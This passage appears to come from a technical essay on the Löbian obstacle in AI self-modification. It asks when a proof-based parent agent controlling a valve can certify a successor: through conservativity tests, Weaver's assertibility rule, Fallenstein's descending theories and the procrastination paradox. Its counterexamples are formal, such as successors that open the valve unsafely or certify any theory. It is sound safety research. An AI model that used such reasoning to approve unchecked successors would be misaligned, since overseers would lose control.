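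Some successors pass but have no certificate. To find one, let the program in the definition of F be a search for certificates. If T is Σ1-sound, the search never approves an axiom that T refutes, so F must pass without a certificate. Designers would have no use for this axiom, because it is false. It states that ¬F has a fact-based proof, and if there were such a proof, T would refute F.

An exact copy of the parent's theory can also lack a certificate, depending on how the designers describe it. Prov_S(φ) is a sentence about the program that lists S's axioms, and T may be unable to prove that two programs produce the same list even when they do. Let U be T plus Con(T), and suppose U is consistent. The successor's program lists the axioms of T, but it also searches for a contradiction in U and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if it finds one. Since U is consistent, it never finds one, so S has exactly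 the same axioms as T and passes the test for every Γ.

Suppose T had a certificate for this successor. T proves that if U is inconsistent, then S proves 0 = 1. With the certificate, T would also prove that if U is inconsistent, then T itself proves 0 = 1. Equivalently, T would prove that Con(T) implies Con(U). Since U has Con(T) as an axiom, U would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. The certificate is trivial under the plain description "S has the axioms of T", but the parent cannot switch to that description because the successor's source code contains the other program.

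Feferman's cautious description carries the opposite risk. T proves the cautious version of any theory consistent, even if the theory is inconsistent, because the description leaves out whatever would cause a contradiction. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because no program can carry out the description, which requires deciding whether finite sets of axioms are consistent, a Π1 question. A parent that accepted such a consistency proof without looking at the description could approve any successor. The parent would also have to prove that each actual axiom of S counts under the description, which leads back to the infinite list of sentences Con(S|n).

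### A decidable logic for axioms about provability

For one narrow kind of axiom, a computer can find out whether a certificate exists. Petr Hájek and Franco Montagna studied the general laws of Π1-conservativity in 1990. Let A ▷ B mean that T plus B proves no Π1 sentence that T plus A does not prove. The logic ILM combines the laws of provability, including Löb's theorem, with these principles:

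- If T proves A → B, then A ▷ B.
- If A ▷ B and B ▷ C, then A ▷ C.
- If A ▷ C and B ▷ C, then (A or B) ▷ C.
- If A ▷ B and T plus A is consistent, then T plus B is consistent.
- Con(T plus A) ▷ A. This is Hilbert's argument again.
- If A ▷ B, then (A and Prov_T(C)) ▷ (B and Prov_T(C)).

The last principle depends on Γ containing Π1 sentences. Suppose T plus B plus Prov_T(C) proves Safe(a). Then T plus B proves "if T proves C, then Safe(a)". This sentence is still Π1 because Prov_T(C) is Σ1, so T plus A proves it too.

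Hájek and Montagna proved that if T is Σ1-sound and has enough induction, ILM yields exactly the laws of this kind that T proves for all sentences A, B and C. An algorithm can decide whether a given law follows from ILM.

As an example, let G be the axiom "if T is consistent, then so is T plus Con(T)". If T plus Con(T) is consistent, T does not prove G, because otherwise T plus Con(T) would prove its own consistency. But T plus G still passes, because T plus ¬Con(T) passes and ¬Con(T) ▷ G. The first fact is the earlier result, which ILM also yields. The second holds because T proves ¬Con(T) → G, since G is trivially true if T is inconsistent.

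G is therefore a new axiom about whole numbers that the parent can certify, and it is true if T plus Con(T) is consistent.

A shortcut, inferred here from the same facts, works for axioms built only from "provable in T", the sentence 0 = 1 and logical connectives. The parent replaces every outermost claim of the form "T proves ..." with "true" and evaluates the result. The axiom passes if the result is true and fails if it is false. For example, Con(T) is "not (T proves 0 = 1)", which becomes "not true", so it fails. The shortcut works because an inconsistent T proves everything. If the result is true, the axiom follows from ¬Con(T) and passes for the same reason as G. If the result is false, the axiom implies Con(T).

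ILM treats a sentence like Safe(a) as a propositional letter with no internal structure. The parent can use ILM to confirm that an upgrade is acceptable whatever Safe(a) is, but cannot use any facts about valves in an ILM proof.

### Translating one proof at a time

The parent could also require a proof in T of each safety theorem the successor wants to act on, instead of checking conservativity in general. If S is conservative over the safety-relevant sentences, such a proof always exists, and a search through T's proofs will eventually find it. How much work this takes depends on the successor. For ZF plus V=L, one can translate a proof line by line, and the result is only moderately longer.

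ACA0 proofs can grow much more when translated into Peano arithmetic. The translation replaces each set with a formula that defines it. But a proof may establish a lemma about every set of numbers and then apply it to several sets. No single formula can stand for "every set", so the translator has to remove the general lemma and prove each application separately. Those applications may rely on other general lemmas, which must also be removed. Each round of removal can make the proof exponentially longer, so the total growth follows a tower of exponents: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits.

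Solovay and Pavel Pudlák showed that no translation can avoid growth of this kind. Their examples are statements that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than some enormous bound. Peano arithmetic can prove these statements, but only with proofs about as long as the bound itself, up to a fixed power. ACA0 can use sets that record which sentences are true. As Hájek explains, it proves that there is such a set for all formulas with codes below 0, and that if there is one for codes below j, there is one for codes below j + 1. It cannot conclude that there is one for every j, because its induction axiom does not cover claims about the existence of sets. But it can reach any particular j without going through every step. It defines successively shorter initial segments of the numbers, each closed under faster-growing operations, and so reaches a tower of n exponents in a proof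 whose length grows only modestly with n.

The tower also measures how much the successor's ideal elements can shorten proofs. The successor proves no new theorems about whole numbers, but it can prove in a few pages some statements whose shortest proof in the parent's theory would not fit in the observable universe. A parent that insists on reading a translation of every proof would lose this advantage, whereas one certificate of fixed length covers all of these proofs.

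### Gates in existing provers

Programs that check mathematical proofs already restrict how users may extend them. HOL provers, which use higher-order logic, let a user define a new constant c by an equation c = t, where t is an expression that already has a meaning and does not contain c. The prover can check the form of the definition without searching for proofs. Replacing c with t turns any proof of a statement that doesn't mention c into a proof that doesn't use c. This replacement can make proofs much longer when definitions build on each other. If each of thirty constants is defined as the sum of two copies of the one before, writing out the last one takes more than a billion copies of the first expression.

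Milawa, a prover that Jared Davis developed in the 2000s, lets users replace its proof checker. A user must first prove, with the current checker, that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, the original rules also prove that formula. This is the conservativity test when Γ contains every sentence. The new checker proves no new theorems, but it can accept much larger steps and therefore shorter proofs.

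Amin applies the idea to programs that rewrite the interpreter running them. A proposer, which may be a language model, submits a change with a proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. In her main example, the proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, where "conservative" refers to the results of existing programs instead of theorems. The checker admits a change that gives meaning to a number in function position, so that (2 3 4) yields 24, while (+ 1 2) still yields 3. It rejects a wrapper that doubles every numerical result, for which no such proof exists.

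Another program in the same collection, *climber*, admits new axiom schemes to a small logical theory but requires a proof of soundness instead of conservativity. The proposer must prove in Lean, a separate and much stronger system, that every instance of the scheme is true. *climber* can therefore admit axioms that a conservativity test would reject. One is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in classical logic but not provable in the initial theory. Another is the reflection principle for the initial theory, which lets the enlarged theory prove the initial theory's consistency.

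This works because the soundness proof takes place in Lean. A parent that accepts only proofs in T has no such outside system, and by Löb's theorem it could not prove its own reflection principle sound in T. The example is also far from arithmetic. The documentation of *climber* describes it as a "propositional, one-rung skeleton" of the hierarchies that logicians study, and its notion of provability refers only to the initial theory. That theory has no rules about provability, so a three-valued truth table is enough to show that it cannot prove its own consistency, without Gödel's theorem.

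## If the successor passes, can the parent conclude that its actions are safe?

Suppose that the parent has a certificate for a successor with stronger axioms, so T proves that S is Π1-conservative over T. Before building the successor, the parent still has to satisfy its own action rule by proving in T that every setting the successor chooses is safe. It can get most of the way:

1. T proves: for every setting a, if the successor chooses a, then S proves Safe(a). This comes from the successor's source code.
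2. T proves: for every setting a, if S proves Safe(a), then T proves Safe(a). This is the certificate.
3. T therefore proves: for every setting a, if the successor chooses a, then T proves Safe(a).
4. The action rule requires a proof in T of: for every setting a, if the successor chooses a, then Safe(a).

To get from line 3 to line 4, the parent needs Prov_T(Safe(a)) → Safe(a), the reflection principle for its own theory. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for settings that it already proves safe. Line 3 is also exactly what the source code alone would have told the parent about a successor that reasons from T. So the certificate makes a stronger successor as trustworthy as an equal one, and the parent cannot approve an equal one either. (This is an inference from Löb's theorem.)

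Without the certificate, T proves only that the successor's choices are safe if S is consistent. The certificate lets T prove that they are safe if T itself is consistent. Designers may be willing to assume T's consistency, but the parent cannot prove it.

### Acting on what is provable

One might change the action rule instead of the proof. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs from the machine's own axioms. The assistant reports a proof of A, the sentence that would permit some action. The machine now knows that A is provable, but without the reflection principle it cannot infer A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant, because there may be a short proof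 that A is provable when every proof of A is too long to write down.

A wider rule, under which "T proves A" permits whatever A permits, solves both problems. It would also make a conservative successor much more useful as an assistant (an inference). Suppose the successor only reports safety theorems and does not touch the valve. When it presents a proof of Safe(a) in S, the parent checks the proof and uses the certificate to derive "T proves Safe(a)". The wider rule lets the parent act immediately, whereas the original rule would still require the proof in T, which may be too long to fit in the observable universe if T is Peano arithmetic and S is ACA0.

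The wider rule is reliable if T is Σ1-sound, because whenever T proves "T proves Safe(a)", T does prove Safe(a). The rule then permits only actions that a long enough search would also have permitted. But if T falsely proves its own inconsistency, the wider rule permits every action, just as such a theory certifies every successor.

The parent can even approve a successor that moves the valve once. Suppose the successor chooses its setting at step 40, after a calculation that always finishes. Whatever setting it chooses, T can prove by calculation that it chooses that setting, and by line 3, T proves that the setting is safe. The parent can carry out this argument without running the calculation, so T proves "T proves that the setting chosen at step 40 is safe", which is enough for approval under the wider rule.

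### Successors that keep choosing

A controller normally makes a choice at every step. Let D(s) be "the setting that the successor chooses at step s is safe". By the same argument, T proves

for every s, T proves D(s).

The parent needs to establish "for every s, D(s)" or, under the wider rule, "T proves that, for every s, D(s)". Both require a single proof that covers all the steps, but the parent has only shown that each step has its own proof.

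Weaver shows that no consistent theory T of the relevant kind can always infer "for every g, A(g)" from "for every g, T proves A(g)". Let A(g) be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that, for every g, T proves A(g), because if g does not code such a proof, T can establish this by calculation, and if g does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then infer that A(g) holds for every g, it would prove its own consistency.

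The earlier example of a valve with two settings shows that the gap can matter. Suppose that at step s the successor checks the first s candidate proofs in S. The successor opens the valve wide if one of them proves that the wide-open valve is safe, and otherwise chooses the trickle. T proves that the wide-open valve is unsafe, and S does too because it contains T. The successor will therefore open the valve wide at some step if and only if S is inconsistent. So "for every s, D(s)" is equivalent in T to Con(S), which T does not prove if S is consistent. If T is Σ1-sound, it does not prove "T proves Con(S)" either, because that is a false Σ1 sentence. The parent therefore cannot approve this successor under either rule.

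Weaver also describes a case, in a formulation he credits to Cameron Freer, where the machine proves "A, or T proves A" without proving either half. Intuitively this should be enough, since A is true in the first case and provable, hence true, in the second. Con(T) is an example. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(T), so T proves "either T is consistent, or T proves that it is". But a Σ1-sound T proves neither half.

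Both cases lead to Con(T) for the same reason. For any Π1 sentence A, T proves "A, or T proves A" exactly when it proves "if T is consistent, then A". If T is consistent, the Π1 sentences it proves are true, and if it is inconsistent, it proves A anyway. The quantified case works the same way. We can infer that widening the rule to cover these two cases as well would let the parent act on exactly the safety claims that T plus Con(T) proves, which would in effect give it Con(T) as an axiom.

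Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a rule that allows any number of nested "provably"s, so an agent may act if T proves that Safe(a) is provable, or provably provable, and so on. This rule also fails. If parent and successor both follow it, the parent can prove that each of the successor's choices has some number of "provably"s in front of its safety claim. But to approve the successor, the parent needs a proof with one definite number, and it has no bound on the successor's numbers.

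T cannot prove such a bound in general. Suppose T proved that if 0 = 1 preceded by some number of "provably"s is true, then 0 = 1 preceded by five is true. Then T would prove that the sentence with six implies the sentence with five. This implication is the reflection principle for the sentence with five, so by Löb's theorem T would prove that sentence. But the sentence is a false Σ1 claim, which a Σ1-sound theory does not prove. The rule also fails in the disjunctive case, because T proves neither Con(T) nor any of its nested versions.

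Weaver also rejects deleting "provable" wherever it occurs. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Deleting both mentions of provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", to the agent's language. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. One axiom scheme is "if A, then A is assertible". Other axioms let the agent reason with "and", "or" and "if-then" inside assertibility claims. The important axiom for quantified sentences is that if A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

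There is no axiom that "A is assertible" implies A. Weaver argues that adopting such an axiom would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including those that use the axiom itself. The agent also cannot assume that a given sentence is either assertible or not.

A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why the restriction is needed. If L is true, the first axiom scheme implies that L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. If assertibility implied truth, L would not be assertible, since it is false. But L is equivalent to "L is not assertible", so L would also be true. Without the step from "assertible" to "true", the agent can prove that L is false but cannot derive this contradiction.

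Let T□ be T plus these axioms and one more, which states that all the others are assertible. T□ proves that all its theorems are assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible, and each inference leads from assertible sentences to an assertible one. T□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Gödel's theorem allows this because T□ does not prove the consistency itself. Weaver shows that if T's axioms are true, T□ proves no false arithmetical sentence and does not prove that any such sentence is assertible.

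Under his new action rule, an agent that has "A is assertible" may do whatever A would permit. In the quantified case, the agent has "for every n, T□ proves A(n)". It infers that A(n) is assertible for every n, then that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible, and it may act on this. In the disjunctive case, each half of "A, or T□ proves A" implies that A is assertible.

The agent still has no proof that A is true. A parent that acts on "Safe(a) is assertible" cannot then derive in T□ that the pressure stays at or below 100. Designers can rely on Weaver's theorem for this, but the theorem assumes that T's axioms are true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Weaver's example is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, but with the assertibility axioms added, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

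The same theory passes the Π1 test over Peano arithmetic. Under the original action rule, a successor that uses this theory never opens the valve wide, provided that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Under Weaver's rule it may do so, because the theory proves that "the wide-open valve is safe" is assertible. Designers who adopt his rule would therefore have to change the test so that Γ includes claims about assertibility as well as safety claims.

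Weaver says that approving a successor that acts is much harder than trusting a proof assistant, because the parent has to endorse all of the successor's future judgements at once. One of his suggestions is to limit the successor to proving theorems. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Weaver's action rule also applies to its own results, so a successor may act on a sentence with any number of "assertible"s before Safe(a). This seems to recreate the problem of the unknown number of "provably"s, though that is an inference. His construction for successors that act gives each agent a fixed number, one lower than its predecessor's. It uses a formal system he calls "admittedly nonstandard".

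### Successors limited to finitely many axioms

The parent can trust some successors fully under its original action rule if it limits which axioms they use. Suppose T contains Peano arithmetic, and S extends T in the language of arithmetic and is Π1-conservative over T. By the theorem on finite fragments, T then proves Con(S|n) for each n. The parent can therefore restrict the successor to acting only on proofs from S|n, for some n large enough to include the basic axioms of arithmetic.

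The parent proves from the source code that if the successor chooses a setting a, then S|n proves Safe(a). T also proves Con(S|n), so by Hilbert's argument, T proves that every setting the successor chooses is safe.

This is the proof that the action rule requires. It covers all of the successor's choices, however long the successor runs. (The application to agents is an inference from the theorem.)

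The fragment can prove sentences that T cannot. Let T be Peano arithmetic, and let S add the axiom G from the earlier discussion of certificates, "if T is consistent, then so is T plus Con(T)". If we list G first, every fragment contains an axiom that T does not prove. The successor can therefore prove something new about whole numbers, and the parent can still prove that the successor's safety claims are true. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the fragment lacks most of T's induction axioms and so does not contain T.

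Passing the test lets the parent trust only the successor's Π1 claims. If the successor's extra axiom is ¬Con(T), the parent can still prove that the successor's safety claims are true, even though the axiom is false.

If the successor finds a proof of Safe(a) that needs an induction axiom outside its fragment, it is not allowed to act on that proof until the parent has approved a larger fragment.

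The parent cannot let the successor choose n, because the parent would then have to prove "for every n, S|n is consistent". That statement is equivalent to Con(S), since any contradiction uses only finitely many axioms. This is another of Weaver's quantified cases, because the certificate shows only that T proves each Con(S|n) separately.

### Adding Con(T) as an unproved commitment

The parent lacks only Con(T), so the designers could add it as an axiom and have the parent reason from U, which is T plus Con(T). U proves lines 1 to 3 at the start of this section because T does, and with Con(T) it also proves line 4. The parent can then approve a successor that reasons from all of S. This leaves open whether anyone is justified in adopting an axiom that T does not prove.

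Some philosophers argue that anyone who accepts T is already committed to it. In his lecture slides *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026), the logician Volker Halbach examines the thesis that whoever accepts a theory is also committed to accepting statements that express its soundness, and can repeat the step for the enlarged theory. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) derives from a few general principles that such commitments include at least the uniform reflection principle. For each formula A, this principle states that for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n). Halbach notes that over Peano arithmetic it is equivalent to the step from "for every n, T proves A(n)" to "for every n, A(n)". On this view, accepting T commits us to the step that Weaver's machine could not take.

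In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) defends a weaker thesis. He thinks that someone who accepts Peano arithmetic can come to know that it is consistent without justifying that claim, though he denies that rationality requires her to accept it. She first notices that she is disposed to believe whatever Peano arithmetic proves, then realises that a contradiction would undermine her whole project. She must then either accept the axioms less than fully or keep her full acceptance and believe that they are consistent. If she does the latter, she can translate her belief into the arithmetical sentence Con(T), where T is Peano arithmetic.

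Horsten does not claim that this argument works for stronger reflection principles. It also depends on already having good reasons for the axioms. His counterexample is someone who relies on a guru merely because she assumes he is holy. Reflection may lead her to believe that the guru is reliable, but she has no right to that belief. He also thinks a mathematician who has doubts about ZFC can rationally become more cautious about its axioms instead of believing they are consistent.

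For Horsten, accepting a theory includes using it as a guide to action, for example by building a bridge from a design that relies on its theorems. A parent that follows the action rule uses T in this way, which makes his account a natural fit. But the parent cannot carry out the steps he describes, because its action rule recognises only proofs in T. The designers would have to do the reflecting and then install Con(T) as an axiom. If they have good reasons to believe T's axioms, Horsten's argument gives them some support for doing so. (The application to designers and agents is an inference.)

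Halbach concludes that "Implicit commitment is a delusion." He thinks that people who accept a theory readily accept further assumptions, such as a theory of truth for its sentences, use them to piece together an informal proof that the theory is sound, and then forget that they needed them. He says he would not accept Horsten's argument in a logic exam in place of a proof of soundness by induction.

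He also raises what he calls the overthinking objection, that reflecting on a reasonable theory can lead to a contradiction. His main example adds to Peano arithmetic a truth predicate that applies even to sentences about truth. The axioms make "not A" true exactly when A is not true, with similar rules for "and" and "every". This theory is conservative over Peano arithmetic, so as a successor it would pass the test for every class of arithmetical sentences. He then adds the claim that everything provable in the theory is true, and repeats this for each new theory. Every finite stage proves only true arithmetical sentences, but the union of the finite stages is ω-inconsistent, and one more step makes the theory inconsistent.

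This is a good reason not to give an agent general permission to add reflection principles, but a much weaker objection to adding Con(T) once. Designers who can prove T sound with a theory of truth do not need the thesis of implicit commitment, because their proof also establishes Con(T). The parent can start with Con(T) even if it cannot reconstruct the proof.

The 2021 forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that agents do not need to prove soundness. Whether a logic is sound depends on how its symbols relate to the world, which the logic alone cannot settle. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reach wrong conclusions by valid steps. The post concludes that every agent that acts on its reasoning already holds a "metalogical belief" that this reasoning is sound. The agent can extend this belief to other agents' proofs and revise it if experience contradicts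 it.

A commenter replied that this only creates a new system, which trusts the old logic but not itself. The agent could trust others that use the old logic, but not those that share its metalogical belief. The post's author answered that a subordinate does not need the belief, since it only has to produce proofs in the original logic. The commenter also asked how the agent would act differently if the belief never entered its reasoning, and the author replied that the agent's reasoning does not change. The belief therefore does not help the proof-based parent, because its action rule still requires line 4.

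If Con(T) enters the reasoning as an axiom, both sides are partly right. A parent with U can approve a successor with S, as the author suggests. But S passed the test over T, so it does not prove Con(T), the axiom the parent used to approve the successor. The parent is therefore again handing over to a successor whose theory is weaker than its own on safety claims.

Suppose the designers also give the successor Con(T), so that it reasons from S plus Con(T). The old certificate no longer applies, because a theory that is Π1-conservative over T may not stay conservative when both gain the same axiom. For example, T plus ¬Con(T) is Π1-conservative over T, but adding Con(T) makes it inconsistent. Even if the parent finds a new certificate that S plus Con(T) is Π1-conservative over U, it can prove only that if the successor chooses a, then U proves Safe(a). To conclude that a is safe, the parent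 would need Con(U), which U cannot prove if it is consistent.

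## Can the test support an unlimited chain of successors?

Giving the parent Con(T) as an axiom is enough for only one handover. The successor reasons from S, which lacks that axiom, so it is in the same position as the parent before it was given the axiom. A self-improving agent might rewrite itself thousands of times, and its designers would want to know what the last successor can still prove about the valve.

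Conservativity carries through any number of steps. Let S₁, S₂, S₃, … be the successors' theories, where S₁ is Γ-conservative over T and each later theory is Γ-conservative over the one before it. If S₃ proves Safe(a), then so does S₂, hence S₁, hence T. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) express conservativity between two theories with the same formula as the test, "for every φ in Γ, Prov_S(φ) → Prov_T(φ)". With the test in this form, a parent with certificates in T for two consecutive steps can combine them into one certificate with a single line of logic.

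The thousandth successor therefore proves no safety claim that T does not prove. If each theory contains the one before it, the successors also keep all of T's safety theorems. The union of all the theories then passes the test too, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms and some Sₙ contains them all. The designers have to keep Γ the same in every test. If the first test covers claims about pressure and the second covers only claims about temperature, the second successor may prove a claim about pressure that T does not prove.

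### Passing on the test itself

Demski and colleagues warn that a desirable property of an agent rarely persists in isolation, because any argument that later versions will keep it relies on other properties that must also persist. Applying this warning to conservativity is an inference, but conservativity is a good example because it constrains the successor's axioms and not what the successor builds. A successor might reason from T itself and move the valve only on the basis of proofs, yet give control of the valve to any program that requests it.

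The designers therefore need a rule for building as well as one for acting. The original action rule does not work for this chain because, by Löb's theorem, the parent cannot use it to approve even a successor as strong as itself. Suppose the designers trust T and let an agent build a successor whenever the agent has a certificate for that successor and the successor's code contains both rules.

If Γ contains only Π1 sentences, this still fails at the second step. T plus ¬Con(T) passes with a certificate, but because it proves its own inconsistency, an agent using it can certify any theory, including T plus the axiom that the wide-open valve is safe. The third agent then opens the valve wide, even though every agent has obeyed both rules. This doesn't contradict the transitivity of conservativity, because the second certificate is false.

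One repair is to add Σ1 sentences to Γ. If T is Σ1-sound, every successor that passes is then also Σ1-sound, so its certificates are reliable and its own successors pass too. Alternatively, the test could require every agent in the line to produce its certificates in T, comparing each new theory directly with T. This keeps Γ small, but it excludes upgrades whose conservativity only a later theory can prove.

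### A chain in which each agent trusts the next

Even with these repairs, no agent in the chain can prove that its successor's safety claims are true if the successor's theory contains the agent's own. In Fallenstein's sequence of theories, each theory does prove that the next one's Π1 claims are true. The sequence came out of a workshop in December 2013, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced it alongside Yudkowsky's note on the procrastination paradox.

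Let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on now stand for Fallenstein's theories. Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

One short program can print the axioms of Tₙ for any given n, and the diagonal lemma lets the axiom refer to that program. The definition is therefore not circular, even though T₀ mentions T₁, which mentions T₂, and so on without end.

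Assume that ZFC is consistent. Then n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, and Peano arithmetic can verify this by checking n alone. So Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Because consistency and Π1-soundness are equivalent, Tₙ also proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true.

It is less obvious that the theories are consistent. Fallenstein's proof goes as follows.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let k be the smallest number that codes a contradiction, say 3. The extra axiom of T₃ then has a false condition and adds nothing, so T₃ is just Peano arithmetic. T₂ is Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, T₁ adds the consistency of that theory, and T₀ goes one step further. ZFC proves that all theories built in this way are consistent, whatever k is. So T₀ is consistent.
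2. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Equivalently, it proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
3. Suppose that T₀ really were inconsistent. This would be a true Σ1 sentence, so ZFC would prove it. By line 2, ZFC would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. So T₀ is consistent.
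4. T₀ proves Con(T₁). If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove that too and contradict itself. So T₁ is consistent, and the same step leads on to T₂, T₃ and all the others.

Tₙ is sound because its only axiom outside Peano arithmetic is the conditional, whose conclusion, that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, is true by line 4.

The original action rule therefore lets an agent that reasons from T₀ hand control of the valve to a successor that reasons from T₁. The approval covers everything the successor does, including building further agents, because each safety claim is about the pressure at every later step.

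Each agent can prove its own handover safe when the time comes, but no agent can prove in advance that the handovers will always go through. This limits progress, not safety (an inference). To see why no such proof exists, suppose that Peano arithmetic proved "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)", and let X be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent". Reason in Peano arithmetic, and assume that X is provable there. Then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. It also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is X. Peano arithmetic thus proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. But X is false, so the supposition fails. Pakhomov and Walsh report that Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay independently proved that computable sequences of this kind exist, and that none of them provably descends at every step.

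### The price of full trust

Each theory in the sequence is slightly weaker than the one before. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, because the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π1 sentence and Tₙ proves that the Π1 theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true. Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove.

This hierarchy never runs out, since the indices go up and every theory contains Peano arithmetic, whereas the earlier one that started from T₇ ran out after seven rewrites. Fallenstein also considers the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of mathematical strength. These never increase along the sequence, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so they eventually stay the same. Fallenstein conjectures that they are equal from the start.

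The loss can still matter for the valve. Suppose that Safe(a) is equivalent to Con(T₅). Then T₀ to T₄ prove it and T₅ does not, so only the first five agents in the line may use setting a. Every agent in the line may use a setting that Peano arithmetic proves safe.

A fully trusted successor cannot prove everything its predecessor can. If T proves that S is Π1-sound, then T proves Con(S), a Π1 sentence that S cannot prove if it is consistent and contains basic arithmetic. So if S extends T and T is consistent, T cannot prove that S is Π1-sound. Agents also cannot recover the lost theorems by arranging successors in a cycle. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that if T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent, and T₂ proved T₀ consistent, then T₀ could combine these proofs to prove its own consistency.

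The designers must therefore choose between a conservative successor, which may contain the parent's whole theory, and Fallenstein's successor, which the parent can trust without assuming its own consistency.

### Combining the two

A successor can be weaker on Π1 sentences and stronger on others, which makes the choice less stark. The following construction is an inference from the results above.

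Let Tₙ⁺ be ACA₀ plus the extra axiom of Tₙ, where ACA₀ is the theory that adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic. A parent with T₀ wants to build a successor with T₁⁺, which has axioms about sets that T₀ cannot express.

ACA0 is conservative over Peano arithmetic for all sentences about numbers, so it remains conservative when both theories gain the same axiom about numbers. To see this, suppose that T₁⁺ proves Safe(a). Then ACA0 proves "if the extra axiom of T₁ holds, then Safe(a)". This sentence is about numbers, so Peano arithmetic proves it too, and T₁ proves Safe(a). Peano arithmetic can formalize this whole argument, which gives the parent both of the steps it needs:

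1. T₀ proves: for every setting a, if T₁⁺ proves Safe(a), then T₁ proves Safe(a). This is a certificate.
2. T₀ proves: for every setting a, if T₁ proves Safe(a), then Safe(a). This is Fallenstein's result.

So T₀ proves that the successor's safety theorems are true, and the parent may build the successor under the original action rule. The certificate has to compare the successor with T₁, because a certificate over T₀ would lead only to "T₀ proves Safe(a)", and the parent would again need reflection for its own theory. Löb's theorem does not block the argument, because T₁⁺ does not contain T₀. T₁⁺ proves exactly the sentences about numbers that T₁ proves, which do not include Con(T₁).

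The chain can continue because T₁⁺ contains T₁, so it proves that T₂ is consistent and can approve T₂⁺ by the same two steps. But T₁⁺ already has all the set axioms, so each later theory is only a part of the one before it. To add something at every step, the designers could instead give the nth successor Tₙ together with n truth predicates, one on top of another, whose only axioms have the form "φ is true if and only if φ". Peano arithmetic can prove that these predicates yield no new theorems about numbers. Every successor then has a predicate that its parent lacked, and every parent can prove its successor's safety claims true.

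The table compares the three chains. For Fallenstein's sequence and the combined one, it assumes that ZFC is consistent.

| Chain | New theorems outside Γ | Π1 theorems at each step | What the parent proves about the successor's Π1 theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative theories, each containing the last | Possible at every step | The same | They are true if the parent's theory is consistent |
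| Fallenstein's sequence | None | Fewer | They are true |
| Combined, with truth predicates | At every step | Fewer | They are true |

The combined chain shows that a successor can have stronger axioms and still be fully trusted if the extra strength lies outside Γ and the successor gives up a little strength inside it. This falls far short of unrestricted self-improvement, because no agent in the chain proves a safety claim that T₀ could not prove, and some agents prove fewer.

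### Goals that allow procrastination

All of this concerns Π1 claims, and the procrastination paradox shows why it does not extend to every goal. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants a button pressed at some time and trusts its own theory, so it keeps leaving the job to its later self. The same problem can arise when each agent in an endless line trusts the next, even if none of them trusts its own theory.

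Suppose that a computable sequence of theories contains Peano arithmetic and that each Tₙ has the full reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it. (The agent is idealized, because no program can always find out that a proof does not exist.)

1. Reason in Tₙ about agent n + 1. Either it presses the button, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after it will.
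2. In the second case, reflection for Tₙ₊₁ implies that some agent after it really will.
3. In both cases, some agent after agent n presses the button. So Tₙ proves this.
4. The same holds for every n, so every agent leaves the button to the others and nobody ever presses it.

Every Tₙ therefore proves a false sentence, so the ordinary numbers alone cannot satisfy its axioms. If Tₙ is consistent, some structure does satisfy them, but it must contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones, as with T plus ¬Con(T), and the button gets pressed only at one of those. Logicians call such structures nonstandard models, and the theorem is that theories in a sequence like this have only nonstandard models.

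Consistent sequences of this kind exist. Fallenstein notes that an earlier infinite sequence by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff is consistent but unsound. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce a similar one that Albert Visser published in 1988. Its nth theory has reflection for the next theory as long as no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, and otherwise it contains only basic arithmetic. The consistency proof is essentially Fallenstein's, but the soundness proof no longer works, because each of Visser's axioms is that the next theory is sound, which depends on the soundness of the one after it, and so on forever. The extra axiom in Fallenstein's theories is only that the next theory is consistent, which we could establish separately.

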